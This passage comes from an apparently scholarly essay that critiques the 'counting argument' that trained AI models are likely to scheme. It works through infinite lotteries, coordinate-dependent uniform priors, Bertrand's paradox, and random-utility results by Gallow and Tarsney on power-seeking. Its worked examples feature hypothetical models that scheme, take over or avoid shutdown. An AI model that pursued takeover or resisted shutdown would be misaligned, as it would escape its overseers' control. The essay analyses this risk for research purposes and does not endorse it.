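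The probabilities also add up to 1 in this theory. At every cut-off n, there are n goals with probability 1/n each, so their total is 1, and the total for the whole list is therefore 1 too. De Finetti's approach first takes the limit of each goal's probability, which is zero, and then adds these zeros, which gives 0 instead of 1. Wenmackers argues that infinitesimals avoid this problem because they preserve information about how quickly each probability shrinks.

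The probability of the even-numbered goals depends on the cut-offs. Their share of the first n goals is 1/2 when n is even and 1/2 − 1/(2n) when n is odd. Their probability is therefore 1/2 if the set of even cut-offs counts as large, and 1/2 − 1/(2α) if the set of odd cut-offs does. Benci and colleagues let the user choose between these values by selecting a family of finite sets of goals. A family made up of the first 2 goals, the first 4, the first 6 and so on gives 1/2, while one made up of the first 1, the first 3, the first 5 and so on gives the smaller value. They also consider the cut-offs 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on, where the m-th cut-off is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to m. Any whole number k divides all of these cut-offs from some point on, so a set that contains every k-th goal has probability exactly 1/k.

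The choice of family can also change a probability by much more than an infinitesimal amount. The theory requires only that every goal belongs to some set in the family and that any two sets fit inside a third. Suppose the first set contains the first 99 scheming goals and the first benign goal, the second contains the first 198 scheming goals and the first two benign ones, and so on. The probability of scheming is then exactly 99%. If the sets instead contain 99 benign goals for every scheming one, it is 1%. In both cases, all the goals have the same infinitesimal probability.

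Benci and colleagues show that rounding each probability to the nearest ordinary number gives a finitely additive distribution of the kind de Finetti accepted. Using infinitesimals therefore gives the same values for the probability of scheming as de Finetti's approach, to within an infinitely small difference.

The theory does have advantages. Only an impossible event has probability zero, and adding a goal to a set always makes the set more probable. Suppose we learn that a model has one of ten particular goals, seven of which are scheming goals. The probability of scheming is then (7/α)/(10/α), or 70%. With de Finetti's probabilities, the usual formula for conditional probability would divide zero by zero.

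However, the arguments about weighted draws still apply to infinitesimal probabilities. For every goal n, 1/α is smaller than 1/2^n, so every goal is still more likely in the weighted draw. Easwaran adapted this argument from one that the philosopher Alexander Pruss used against infinitesimals. Howson notes another objection by Pruss, that infinitesimals barely change Dubins's example. If researchers discover the model's goal, the probability of the uniform hypothesis falls to an infinitesimal instead of zero.

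Pruss also objects that infinitesimal probabilities are incompatible with certain symmetries. For example, moving every goal one place along the list turns the set {1, 2, 3, …}, which has probability 1, into {2, 3, 4, …}, which lacks one goal and so has probability 1 − 1/α. The move therefore changes the probability by an infinitesimal amount. Any theory that gives each goal a positive probability and keeps finite additivity has this problem. De Finetti's distributions can avoid it, because under them removing one goal from a set does not change the set's probability.

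On his blog, Pruss (2022) distinguishes two demands on a fair lottery. The weak demand is that if one set is less likely than another, it remains so when we reshuffle both sets in the same way. The strong demand, relabelling invariance, is that reshuffling a set never changes how likely it is. Pruss thinks we want the strong one. It is hard to see how any theory could meet that demand for all reshufflings and still be informative about infinite classes of goals, and Norton's attempt illustrates the difficulty.

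### Norton's infinite lottery logic

To keep relabelling invariance, Norton replaces additive probabilities with ranks. He calls finite sets of goals "unlikely" and ranks them by how many goals they contain. He calls sets that leave out only finitely many goals "likely" and ranks them by how many they leave out. All other infinite sets share the middle rank, "as likely as not". The AI's goal is certain to be in the whole list and certain not to be in the empty set.

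If there are infinitely many scheming goals and infinitely many benign ones, both classes have the middle rank, so counting favours neither. This holds even if the list has 99 scheming goals for every benign one, or a million benign goals for every scheming one.

"As likely as not" is the middle rank, not a probability of 50%, and ranks can't be added the way probabilities can. Suppose we divide the scheming goals into those that involve paperclips, those that involve staples and the rest, with infinitely many in each group. Each group has the middle rank, and so does the class of all scheming goals.

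The counting argument would succeed under Norton's rules only if there were finitely many benign goals, but there seem to be infinitely many. If there were a thousand benign goals and infinitely many scheming goals, scheming would be "likely". It would still be "likely" if there were a trillion benign goals, though with a slightly lower rank.

The table compares the three proposals. For the first two columns of values, we count the first n goals on a fixed list and let n grow.

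| Set of goals | De Finetti | Benci and colleagues | Norton |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal | 0 | 1/α | Unlikely |
| Ten goals | 0 | 10/α | Unlikely, but ranks above one goal |
| Every hundredth goal | 1/100 | 1/100, give or take an infinitesimal | As likely as not |
| Every second goal | 1/2 | 1/2 or 1/2 − 1/(2α) | As likely as not |
| All but ten goals | 1 | 1 − 10/α | Likely |

Wenmackers objects that Norton's rules discard too much information. Unlike de Finetti's probabilities, Norton's ranks distinguish a set of one goal from a set of ten, but they can't distinguish every hundredth goal from every second one. All of the distributions that match limiting frequencies give those two sets probabilities of 1/100 and 1/2, so Norton's rules lose information even where the other approaches give a definite answer. Wenmackers also thinks that Norton is answering a different question. The usual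 puzzle concerns the whole numbers in their natural order and requires only that single numbers have equal chances. Norton's rules are for a lottery about which we know only that it has infinitely many tickets and favours none of them.

Wenmackers compares this with a finite lottery with an unknown number of tickets. You couldn't calculate a particular ticket's chance of winning, but you wouldn't give up on probability. You would estimate the number of tickets, perhaps by giving probabilities to several possible numbers, and then look for more information. She agrees with Norton that such a model needs evidence before anyone relies on its results, but thinks building one can help people see what evidence to look for.

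Her objection is convincing for whole numbers but less so for goals. She grants that the usual reason for counting the first n items does not apply if the labels were arbitrary from the start. Goals have no natural order, so Norton's rules may fairly describe what follows from knowing only that there are infinitely many goals of each kind. But for trained models, we also know how training works and what it rewards, and we can study the models it produces. Her advice to look for more information therefore still applies, although that information would probably favour some goals over others.

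We can also keep relabelling invariance without giving all these sets the same rank. *Comparative infinite lottery logic*, a reply to Norton, replaces ranks with comparisons of the form "this set is at most as likely as that one", which satisfy relabelling invariance and a version of additivity. Norton's rules make "every fourth goal" (4, 8, 12, ...) and "every second goal" (2, 4, 6, ...) equally likely. If we compare sets by whether one contains the other, the first can be less likely, because the second contains it. Reshuffling the list doesn't change which set contains which, so this meets Pruss's weak demand. But neither the set of scheming goals nor the set of benign goals contains the other, so this method doesn't tell us which is more likely.

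## Uniformity over continuous goals depends on the coordinates

When goals vary continuously over a bounded range, the standard rules of probability allow a uniform distribution over them. But which distribution counts as uniform depends on how we describe the goals. Suppose a goal puts weight w on the user's interests and the remaining 1 − w on some result in the far future, where w can be any number from 0 to 1. If a goal is benign when w is at least 0.9 and scheming otherwise, a distribution that is uniform in w makes benign goals 10% likely, while one that is uniform in w^10 makes them about 65% likely.

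### Equal probabilities on an interval

The uniform distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1 gives every interval a probability equal to its length, so w is between 0.2 and 0.5 with probability 0.3. A single value such as 0.37 has probability zero, because it lies inside intervals as short as we like.

Zero probabilities led to a contradiction on an infinite list of goals, because countable additivity made the total probability zero. Giving each point zero probability doesn't cause this contradiction on an interval, because countable additivity covers only events that we can list, and the numbers from 0 to 1 are uncountable. As Norton explains in *Uncountable Problems*, a chapter of *The Material Theory of Induction*, standard probability theory doesn't define the sum of uncountably many zeros.

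However, the equal-probability condition now excludes very little. Suppose w is four times as likely to be above 0.5 as below it, with the probability spread smoothly within each half. Each value of w has probability zero, so all the goals are still equally probable. To rule out this distribution, we must require that intervals of equal length have equal probability, and the length of an interval depends on the coordinate we use.

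### Unbounded ranges

There is no uniform distribution on the whole real line. We can cut the line into intervals of length 1 (0 to 1, −1 to 0, 1 to 2 and so on). If equal lengths had equal probabilities, all these intervals would be equally probable. But they form an infinite list, so the proof for lists of goals applies to them. Wenmackers therefore considers a uniform distribution unproblematic on a bounded interval but as paradoxical on the real line as on the whole numbers.

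Norton shows how uniform probability fails on an infinite plane, which could represent goals with two unbounded weights. If we cut the plane into unit squares, we can rearrange them, without changing their areas, so that the squares from one quadrant fill three quadrants and the squares from the other three fill the remaining one. If scheming goals filled three quadrants and benign goals filled one, this rearrangement would swap their shares, so a rule that treats equal areas alike can't make scheming goals more probable.

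Whether a range is bounded can depend on how we describe the goals. Let r = w/(1 − w), the ratio of the weight on the user's interests to the weight on the far future. r is 1 when w is 0.5 and 9 when w is 0.9, and it grows without limit as w approaches 1. So a uniform distribution over these goals exists if we describe them by w, but not if we describe them by r.

### Changing the coordinate

We can calculate how a distribution looks in a new coordinate by using its density, a curve whose area over any interval is the probability of that interval. Let p(w) be the density of w, and let v be another coordinate that always rises, or always falls, as w increases. A short interval of width dw around w contains the same goals as the matching interval of width dv around v, so both must have the same probability. The density q(v) in the new coordinate is therefore

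q(v) = p(w) × |dw/dv|

The last factor corrects for stretching. Where the new coordinate spreads the goals over a longer interval, the density falls in proportion.

Take v = w^10, which also runs from 0 to 1 and puts the goals in the same order. If v is uniform, its density is 1 everywhere, and the formula gives w a density of dv/dw = 10w^9. This is tiny for small w and reaches 10 at w = 1. The probability of a benign goal is the area under this curve from 0.9 to 1:

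1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

We can check this without calculus. The benign goals start at w = 0.9, where v is about 0.35, so they take up about the top 65% of the range of v but only the top 10% of the range of w.

Other coordinates give other answers:

| Coordinate with a uniform distribution | Benign goals | Scheming goals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − (1 − w)^10 | One in ten billion | Almost 100% |
| w | 10% | 90% |
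| w^2 | 19% | 81% |
| w^10 | 65% | 35% |
| w^44 | 99% | 1% |

Coordinates other than w can also be natural. Suppose w is also the chance that the model sides with the user in any one conflict of interest. Then w^10 is the chance that it does so in ten independent conflicts in a row, which might matter more to someone deciding whether to deploy the model. A probability distribution that is uniform over one of these quantities is not uniform over the other.

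### Any smooth distribution is uniform in some coordinate

Suppose a quantity lies between a and b, with a density p(x) that is continuous and positive everywhere on that interval. Let the new coordinate u be the probability that the quantity is at most x, which is the area under the density from a to x. Because the density is always positive, u rises steadily from 0 at a to 1 at b without ever staying level, so each value of x has its own value of u.

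The rate at which u rises is the density, so du/dx = p(x). By the change-of-variables formula, the density of u is p(x) × 1/p(x), which is 1 everywhere. So u is uniform whatever density we started with.

Calling a distribution over goals "uniform" therefore doesn't rule out any smooth distribution until someone specifies the coordinate. Someone who is 99% sure that a model will scheme and someone who is 99% sure that it won't can both describe their beliefs as uniform over goals, in different coordinates.

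### The cube factory and Bertrand's chord

Philosophers know this problem from simpler cases. In "Indifference", a chapter of his 1989 book *Laws and Symmetry*, Bas van Fraassen describes a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of at most 2 cm. If edge length is uniformly distributed, the probability that a cube's edge is at most 1 cm is 1/2. But a cube with an edge of at most 1 cm has faces of at most 1 cm², and face area ranges up to 4 cm², so a uniform distribution over area gives 1/4. Volume ranges up to 8 cm³, so a uniform distribution over volume gives 1/8.

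The three descriptions of the cubes are logically equivalent, yet the principle of indifference gives a different answer for each. The principle assigns equal probability to alternatives that are similar in some respect. In *Simplicity and indifference*, Schwarz uses the factory to show that a defender of the principle has to specify that respect, which is the hard part.

The mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a more famous example in 1888. Draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then randomly choose a chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than the triangle's sides? There are at least three ways to choose:

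- Pick two points on the circle and join them. If we turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point, the chord is longer than a side when the second point falls on the third of the circle opposite that corner. The probability is 1/3.
- Pick a radius, then a point along it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The chord is longer than a side when the point is in the inner half of the radius. The probability is 1/2.
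- Pick a point anywhere inside the circle and draw the chord that has it as a midpoint. The chord is longer than a side when the point falls inside a smaller circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

*Thou shalt not say "at random" in vain* (2018) traces the three answers to uniform distributions over three different pairs of coordinates. Let t be the distance from the centre of the circle to the chord, as a fraction of the radius. The chord is longer than a side exactly when t is less than 1/2. Picking a point along a radius makes t uniform, so the probability is 1/2. Picking a midpoint inside the circle makes t² uniform, because area grows with the square of distance, so the probability is 1/4. Picking two endpoints makes the angle between the chord and the diameter from one of its ends uniform between 0 and 90 degrees. The sine of this angle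 is t, so t is less than 1/2 when the angle is less than 30 degrees, which has probability 1/3.

Most writers have replied that such problems are not well posed until we know which quantity is uniform. Van Fraassen objects that this reply gives up the principle of indifference, because the principle was supposed to supply probabilities when such information is missing. The same objection applies to the counting argument. Its defender could choose a coordinate for goals and give a reason for the choice, but the conclusion would then depend on that reason rather than on ignorance of what training favours.

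### Map projections of goals

A 2026 forum post about counting arguments in AI safety applies Bertrand's problem to AI goals. Its author compares descriptions of goals to map projections. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator map, although Africa is about fourteen times larger, and a description of goals can similarly enlarge some classes of goals and shrink others. On this view, describing a future AI by its goals already reduces a complicated system to a simpler space, like describing a chord only by its midpoint. People who think they disagree about AI may instead be describing it in different ways.

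The map comparison is apt, but it may make the counting argument look stronger than it is. We can tell that the Mercator map exaggerates Greenland's size because Greenland has a true area on the globe, but goals don't obviously have anything like a true area. The best candidate is the probability that training produces them, which is what the counting argument is meant to estimate.

One commenter objected that one space of possibilities is the right one, even if we don't know which, and that friendly goals would be rare in almost any candidate. This is a version of the claim that all reasonable measures agree. The post's author replied that perhaps only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA sequences for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. Yet evolution has produced many intelligent animals with legs, because it selects for bodies that can move around. Unlike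 Belrose and Pope, the author still thinks counting arguments provide some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers actually train these systems.

### Length as an added structure

The uniform distribution on an interval satisfies the equal-probability condition but not relabelling invariance, which requires that reshuffling the goals never changes the probability of any set. A reshuffling can even turn a set with probability 1 into a set with probability 0.

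The Cantor set is what remains of the interval from 0 to 1 after removing its middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on without end. After n steps, the remaining pieces have a total length of (2/3)^n, which approaches zero, so the Cantor set has probability 0 under the uniform distribution. But it has as many points as the whole interval, because each of its points corresponds to an endless sequence of choices between the left and right piece, and there are as many such sequences as real numbers.

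There are as many removed points as surviving ones, so we can pair each removed point with a surviving one and swap them. The removed points together have probability 1. If they were the benign goals, the probability of a benign goal would be 1 before the swap and 0 after it.

A commenter under one of Pruss's blog posts raised such reshufflings as an objection to requiring relabelling invariance. Pruss replied that a "uniform" choice of a real number isn't a fair lottery, because the structure of the real numbers affects the choice. He also noted that if we insist on relabelling invariance for an uncountable set, every subset that has a probability must have probability 0 or 1. Suppose there are as many scheming goals as benign ones, and as many of each as there are real numbers. Relabelling can swap the two classes, so if they have probabilities, these must be equal. They must also add up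 to 1, so each would be 1/2. Since only 0 and 1 are allowed, neither class can have a probability.

Norton's ranks lead to a similar result. *Uncountable Problems* adds a rank, "unlikely", for countably infinite sets. But if two uncountable classes together make up all the goals, and each has as many members as the real numbers, both are "as likely as not".

We could allow only smooth relabellings, which don't scatter the points, but all of these except y = x and y = 1 − x change the uniform distribution. Norton gives an example that fits the formula y = √(1 − x²). If x is uniform, the interval from x = 0 to x = 0.5 has probability 0.5. The same points run from about y = 0.87 to y = 1, so they have probability 0.13 if y is uniform. Applying the formula to y gives x back, so each label is related to the other in the same way, and that relation can't make x the correct label and y the distorted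 one.

A reason to prefer x must therefore come from something other than the set of points itself, and for physical objects it often does. One of Norton's examples is a long steel beam with defects scattered randomly along it. Under uniform stress, the beam is equally likely to break in any two sections of equal length. Length is a physical property of the beam, and the random scatter of the defects makes it relevant to where the beam breaks. A defender of the counting argument would need to find a similar quantity for goals and explain why training spreads probability evenly over it.

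### When a symmetry picks out a coordinate

Sometimes we can choose a coordinate without knowing the mechanism. Suppose we know only that a point lies on a circle. Rotating the circle leaves everything we know unchanged, so it shouldn't change the probabilities either. If we cut the circle into 360 equal arcs, we can rotate any arc onto any other, so each has probability 1/360. Repeating this with smaller and smaller arcs shows that the probability of any arc is its share of the circumference. The symmetry therefore makes the distribution uniform in the angle rather than in, say, its square.

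Symmetry arguments of this kind have led to successful predictions. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon asked how often a needle, dropped on a floor with parallel lines two needle lengths apart, will touch a line. Assuming that the needle's angle and its distance from the nearest line are uniform gives 1/π, or about 32%. If we instead assume that the needle's extent perpendicular to the lines is uniform, rather than its angle, we get 25%. But that distribution would change if we turned the lines on the floor, so the symmetry rules it out. Van Fraassen reports that experiments agree closely with Buffon's answer, but adds that it is a contingent fact that nature fits the assumptions.

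Symmetry can also resolve the cube factory problem. If the unit of length doesn't matter, the probability of an interval should stay the same when we multiply both its ends by the same number. Only the log-uniform distribution has this property. Under it, the range from 1 to 10 is as likely as the range from 10 to 100. If we know that a cube's edge is between 1 and 3 cm, the probability that it is at most 2 cm is log 2/log 3, or about 63%. The area of a side is then between 1 and 9 cm², and the probability that it is at most 4 cm² is log 4/log 9, which is the same number.

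But this method fails for a mixture of wine and water. Suppose a glass holds 10 cc of liquid, with at least 1 cc of each, and we want the probability that at least half is water. Van Fraassen, following the philosopher Peter Milne, shows that a log-uniform distribution over the proportion of water in the glass gives about 27%, but one over the ratio of wine to water gives 50%. Taking powers of a quantity doesn't change the log-uniform answer, but converting the proportion to the ratio also requires subtraction, which does change it.

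Weights on goals have the same structure as the wine and water, since w is a proportion and r = w/(1 − w) is a ratio. One could argue that r should be log-uniform because the units for measuring the two interests are arbitrary, but this would require choosing limits for r. Without limits, r can be any positive number, so its logarithm can be any real number, and there is no uniform probability distribution on the real line. A benign goal is about 34% likely with limits of 1/1,000 and 1,000, but about 0.7% likely with limits of 1/1,000,000 and 10.

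### The same symmetries can give different answers

Jaynes thought that symmetry made even Bertrand's problem well posed. Bertrand didn't mention the circle's orientation, size or position, so Jaynes argued that the answer should not depend on them. He derived a probability of 1/2 and confirmed it by throwing long straws at a circle on the floor.

In *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, Drory (2015) shows that the same three symmetries can give all of Bertrand's answers. Jaynes's derivation first requires that the distribution not depend on the circle's orientation or size. This leaves a family of distributions in which the chord is longer than a side with probability (1/2)^q, for some positive q. Requiring that the distribution also not depend on the circle's position fixes q. If we throw a straw and then move the circle, the straw stays on the same line but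 the chord gets a new midpoint. This requires q = 1, which gives 1/2. If we instead throw a dart and turn a straw around it until the dart is at the chord's midpoint, moving the circle changes the chord but not the midpoint. This requires q = 2, which gives 1/4.

Drory also obtained 1/3, both by calculation and by experiment. He balanced a pointed stick upright on the edge of a circle and let it fall. In 700 attempts, the stick fell across the circle 363 times. In 123 of those 363 falls, or 34%, the resulting chord was longer than a side of the triangle. He concludes that we need to know how the chord is selected before we can tell what a symmetry requires.

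Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2014), in *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox*, defend the principle of indifference on similar terms. They think the principle is safe if the question is unambiguous and we apply it at the level where the randomness occurs. For a trained model, that level includes its random initial parameters and the order of its training data. Even if both were uniformly distributed, the distribution over goals would depend on how training turns them into goals, and in general it would not be uniform in w or any other coordinate we chose beforehand.

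### Whether goals have a suitable symmetry

*The Principles of Probability* (Swanson, 2025) gives a formal version of the principle of indifference that makes two statements equally probable only if we can exchange the terms in them without changing anything we know. For a point on a circle, this requires a uniform distribution. For a point on a rod, it requires only that the two ends be treated alike, because a point near an end differs from a point in the middle. For a number between 0 and 1, it places no constraint on the distribution, because 0 and 1 have different arithmetical properties. In Bertrand's problem, it requires rotations to make no difference, but allows any answer from 0 to 1.

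The weight w looks more like a number than a point on a circle. A model with w = 1 cares only about the user's interests and a model with w = 0 ignores them, so the two ends are not interchangeable. Even if they were, that symmetry would only make w as likely to be above 0.9 as below 0.1. The probability of a benign goal could then be anything from 0 to 50%. We also know that developers reward models for serving users, which is a reason not to treat the two ends alike.

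Swanson shows that a definition can also create a symmetry. If c is a number between 0 and 1 and we define d as 1 − c, then c and d become interchangeable, and the principle requires c to be as likely to be near 0 as near 1. Defining d by a different formula can instead make c as likely to be below 1/3 as above it. Swanson explains that introducing d changes the problem, because we can no longer tell which number was the original. So it would be a mistake to infer a symmetry between the user's interests and the far future just because their weights add up to 1.

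Some goals do seem interchangeable. If training involves neither paperclips nor staples, we may have no reason to think a model is more likely to end up with one as its goal than the other. But both are scheming goals. To support the counting argument, a symmetry would have to exchange benign goals with scheming ones, and these differ in how they relate to what training rewards.

Neural networks have exact symmetries too. In a standard network, swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But the swap also leaves the model's goals unchanged, so we can't use it to compare the probability of scheming goals with that of benign ones.

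## Drawing a utility function at random

A single weight can't represent most goals, because a model may care about many outcomes to different degrees. Decision theorists represent such a goal with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. An agent with that goal chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. To predict what an AI with an unknown goal would do, some philosophers imagine drawing its utility function at random. This works for a finite number of outcomes, but there are several ways to draw the function, and with many outcomes they can give opposite predictions. With infinitely many outcomes, there is no equivalent of volume on which to base a uniform distribution.

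### Scale and zero point

Suppose a model could take over, stay in service or be shut down, and assigns these outcomes utilities of 15, 10 and 5. A second model assigns them 1, 0.5 and 0. Both are indifferent between staying in service and a gamble with equal chances of takeover and shutdown, and they agree about every other gamble too, so they have the same goal. In general, multiplying all utilities by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change any choices.

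A distribution over raw utilities counts each goal many times, and no uniform distribution covers all triples of real numbers, because their range is unbounded. So we first need a normalisation, a rule that picks one set of numbers for each goal. The most common rule sets the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1. This leaves out a model that is indifferent to everything, since it has no best or worst outcome. With three outcomes, a goal then consists of a ranking and the utility m of the middle outcome, which determines which gambles the model would accept. If m is 0.9, the model would give up the middle outcome for a gamble between the best and the worst only if the chance of the best were above 90%.

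If we draw three utilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 and then normalise them, m is also uniform, so the probability that it exceeds 0.9 is 0.10. If we instead draw them independently from the same normal distribution, that probability is about 0.087.

The second figure also comes from a uniform distribution, but with a different normalisation, which subtracts the average from the three utilities and then scales them so that their squares add up to 1. The possible goals then form a circle, with 60 degrees for each of the six rankings. Independent normal draws make every angle equally likely. As m rises from 0 to 1, the goal, before scaling, moves along one side of an equilateral triangle whose opposite corner is the centre of the circle. Seen from the centre, the last tenth of that side takes up 5.2 of the 60 degrees, or 8.7%. A distribution that is uniform in the angle isn't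 uniform in m, but here the difference is small.

### Gallow's conditions

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), uses random utilities to test the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different goals will pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and a finite number of ways the world could turn out, or "worlds". Sia's desires are "sampled randomly" if our probabilities for them meet four conditions:

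- The utility of each world has a continuous distribution. This gives exact ties between different options probability zero.
- Every world has the same expected utility, μ, so we don't expect Sia to prefer any particular world.
- Each utility is as likely to be above μ by a given amount as below it by that amount.
- The utilities are independent, so learning how much Sia values some worlds tells us nothing about the others.

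Under these conditions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two options with different expected consequences. This is because reflecting every utility around μ, so that μ + 3 becomes μ − 3, gives an equally likely utility function with every preference reversed.

With more than two options, the chances need not be equal. Assuming independence and that each option leads to different worlds, Gallow shows that Sia chooses any given one of n options with probability at least 1/2^(n−1). This minimum is 25% for three options and 12.5% for four.

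Another result requires the stronger assumption that all the utilities come from the same normal distribution. Sia then tends to choose options that leave less to chance, because an average over several worlds varies less than the utility of a single world. Suppose one option leads to a certain world and two others each lead to one of four equally likely worlds. The expected utility of each uncertain option has half the standard deviation of the certain option's utility, so Sia chooses the certain option about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%.

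### Tarsney's conditions

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes less about the distribution. There are finitely many outcomes, at least three, with utilities between 0 and 1. Tarsney compares positions an agent could reach by the gambles each one makes available, and a more powerful position offers a wider range of them. The distribution must meet three conditions:

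- It is symmetric, which means that swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change how likely an assignment is. If one position offers all the gambles of another after we relabel the outcomes, a random agent is then at least as likely to choose it.
- It is regular, which means that every region of utility functions with positive volume has positive probability. If a position offers all the gambles of another and some new ones, this makes the agent strictly more likely to choose it.
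- It is almost surely non-uniform, which means that the agent has probability zero of valuing all outcomes equally. An agent with some preference will always choose a position that extends the available gambles in every direction.

Tarsney doesn't assume independence or any particular shape of distribution because ignorance of an agent's goals doesn't justify either assumption. As a result, the conditions don't determine how much more likely the agent is to choose power, and we can't use them to compare every pair of positions.

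For example, suppose there are ten outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome and gets one of the other nine at random. In the second, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 3/12, leaving 1/12 for each of the others. An "easy to please" agent that gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the rest 1 has an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 11/12 in the second. A "hard to please" agent that gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0 has an expected utility of 1/9 in the first and 1/4 in the second. Tarsney's conditions allow nearly all the probability to go to either type of agent.

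### A gamble on taking over

We can compare the two sets of conditions using the model that could take over, stay in service or be shut down. Suppose that scheming leads to takeover with probability 90% and to shutdown otherwise, while not scheming keeps the model in service. Under a symmetric distribution without ties, the six rankings of the outcomes are equally likely:

- In two rankings, service is the worst outcome, so the model schemes.
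- In two, service is the best outcome, so it doesn't.
- In one, takeover is best and shutdown is worst, so it schemes if m is below 0.9.
- In one, shutdown is best and takeover is worst. The model schemes only for the 10% chance of failure, so m must be below 0.1.

With independent uniform utilities, the probability of scheming is (2 + 0.9 + 0.1)/6, or 1/2. With independent normal utilities it is (2 + 0.913 + 0.087)/6, which is also 1/2, as Gallow's result guarantees. Tarsney's conditions allow any value between 1/3 and 2/3. The probability is close to 1/3 if m is nearly always close to 1, and close to 2/3 if m is nearly always close to 0.

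So drawing the utilities at random doesn't make scheming very likely in this case. A defender of the counting argument could reply that takeover isn't a single outcome, because a model with enough power could bring about any of a vast number of outcomes.

### Many outcomes

Suppose there are n outcomes, and K is any set containing |K| of them. Under a symmetric distribution without ties, each outcome is equally likely to be the model's favourite, so the favourite belongs to K with probability |K|/n. If a deployed model can bring about 100 of a million outcomes without taking over, and the other 999,900 require taking over, the probability that its favourite requires taking over is 99.99%.

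This is the counting argument in a precise form. But whether a model would risk its worst outcome to get its favourite depends on the rest of the distribution. Suppose again that takeover has a 90% chance of success, and that failure leads to the model's worst outcome. The model then schemes if the best of the 100 outcomes available in service has a normalised utility below 0.9.

If the utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that all 100 are below 0.9 is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. If they are independent and normal, then rescaled so that the worst of the million outcomes is 0 and the best is 1, the probability is more than 99%. The best of a million normal draws is typically almost five standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 100 is about two and a half. The best of the 100 is therefore about three quarters of the way from the worst outcome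 to the best, compared with 99% of the way for uniform draws.

Both distributions meet all of Gallow's conditions. With three outcomes, they differ by about one percentage point in how often m is above 0.9. With a million outcomes, one makes scheming almost certain and the other almost impossible.

Gallow finds a related bias in a game where Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's. If the utilities of the n prizes all have the same distribution, the first prize is Sia's favourite with probability 1/n, so Sia usually waits. The four conditions alone don't guarantee this, because they allow some utilities to have a much wider spread than others. If the first prize's utility varies far more than the rest, it is the favourite nearly half the time.

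A commenter on Gallow's posted draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, proposed an example in which Sia can improve technology early on and use it later. Gallow replied that more plans involve seeking power in this way, but those plans also tend to leave more to chance, and he didn't know which effect would be larger. The commenter then objected that the 50% result addresses a different question, because any two complete plans may be equally likely to beat each other even when almost all the best plans begin with improving technology. The commenter seems right that the first step is what matters, since predicting scheming doesn't require knowing which plan the model will follow.

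### Similar outcomes and split outcomes

The formula |K|/n also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. To show this, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state in the theorem by Turner and colleagues with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most rearrangements of the rewards favour going there. If shutdown is one of four outcomes, for example, it has a 25% chance of being the favourite. Replacing it with 97 kinds of sheep-counting raises the chance that one of them is the favourite to 97%.

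Thorstad thinks a defender of the theorem has two options. One is to accept that most agents would choose Dreamland, but then developers could remove the danger by telling AIs about Dreamland. The other is to say that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, but then we can't predict much about what the agent will do from the number of states. The second reply seems better to me, but it applies to takeover too, because a million outcomes that differ only in how the paperclips are arranged shouldn't count as a million separate chances for the model's goals to favor power.

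Two commenters on Gallow's draft likewise objected to independence, because we should expect a model to value similar worlds similarly. One suggested a Gaussian process, which draws the utilities from normal distributions but lets those of similar worlds be correlated. The 50% result would still hold if all the worlds had the same mean, because the reflected utilities would still be as likely as the originals. But the preference for certainty would weaken. In the earlier example, if the utilities of the four worlds in each uncertain option had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, Sia would choose the certain option about 36% of the time instead of 40%.

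Another objection was that the only non-arbitrary distribution over goals is the one that training produces. Gallow replied that he had chosen the most natural distribution he could find, to be charitable to the thesis, and he asked critics to propose a better one. That is a fair reply to people who say that most goals favour power, but it doesn't make his distribution a good estimate of the goals that training produces.

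### Infinitely many outcomes

If we let the number of outcomes grow without limit, |K|/n becomes a limiting ratio, so it depends on the order in which we add outcomes. We can't avoid this by starting with an infinite list, because a symmetric distribution would give every outcome on it the same probability of being the sole favourite. As with equal probabilities for goals, that probability can only be zero, so with probability 1 the model has no sole favourite.

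A utility function over infinitely many outcomes is a point in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and there is no uniform way to measure regions of such a space. In a finite number of dimensions, we can use Lebesgue measure, the standard version of length, area and volume. It is translation-invariant, meaning that moving a region doesn't change its size. *Analysis and Probability on Infinite-Dimensional Spaces* (Eldredge, 2016) proves that in a broad class of infinite-dimensional spaces, no translation-invariant measure can give every ball a positive, finite size.

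For a simple case, take the utility functions whose squared utilities have a finite sum. The distance between two of them is the square root of the sum of their squared differences, as in ordinary geometry. Consider a ball of radius r around the function that gives every outcome 0:

1. For each outcome, take the function that gives it r/2 and gives every other outcome 0. This provides infinitely many points, each at distance r/2 from the centre.
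2. The distance between any two of these points is √(r²/4 + r²/4), or about 0.71r.
3. Put a ball of radius r/4 around each point. Two such balls could overlap only if their centres were less than r/2 apart, so they don't overlap. No part of them is more than 3r/4 from the centre, so they all fit inside the large ball.
4. Moving one small ball can turn it into any other, so under translation invariance they all have the same size, s.
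5. If s is positive, enough small balls have a total size greater than any finite number, so the large ball must be infinite.
6. If s is zero, a countably infinite list of balls of radius r/4 still covers the whole space. By countable additivity, the whole space has size zero.

Restricting the goals to a bounded region doesn't avoid the problem, because steps 1 to 5 take place inside a single ball. Those steps also need only finite additivity.

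Eldredge gives an intuitive reason for the result. In n dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2^n, so the ratio of the two volumes has no sensible value when n is infinite.

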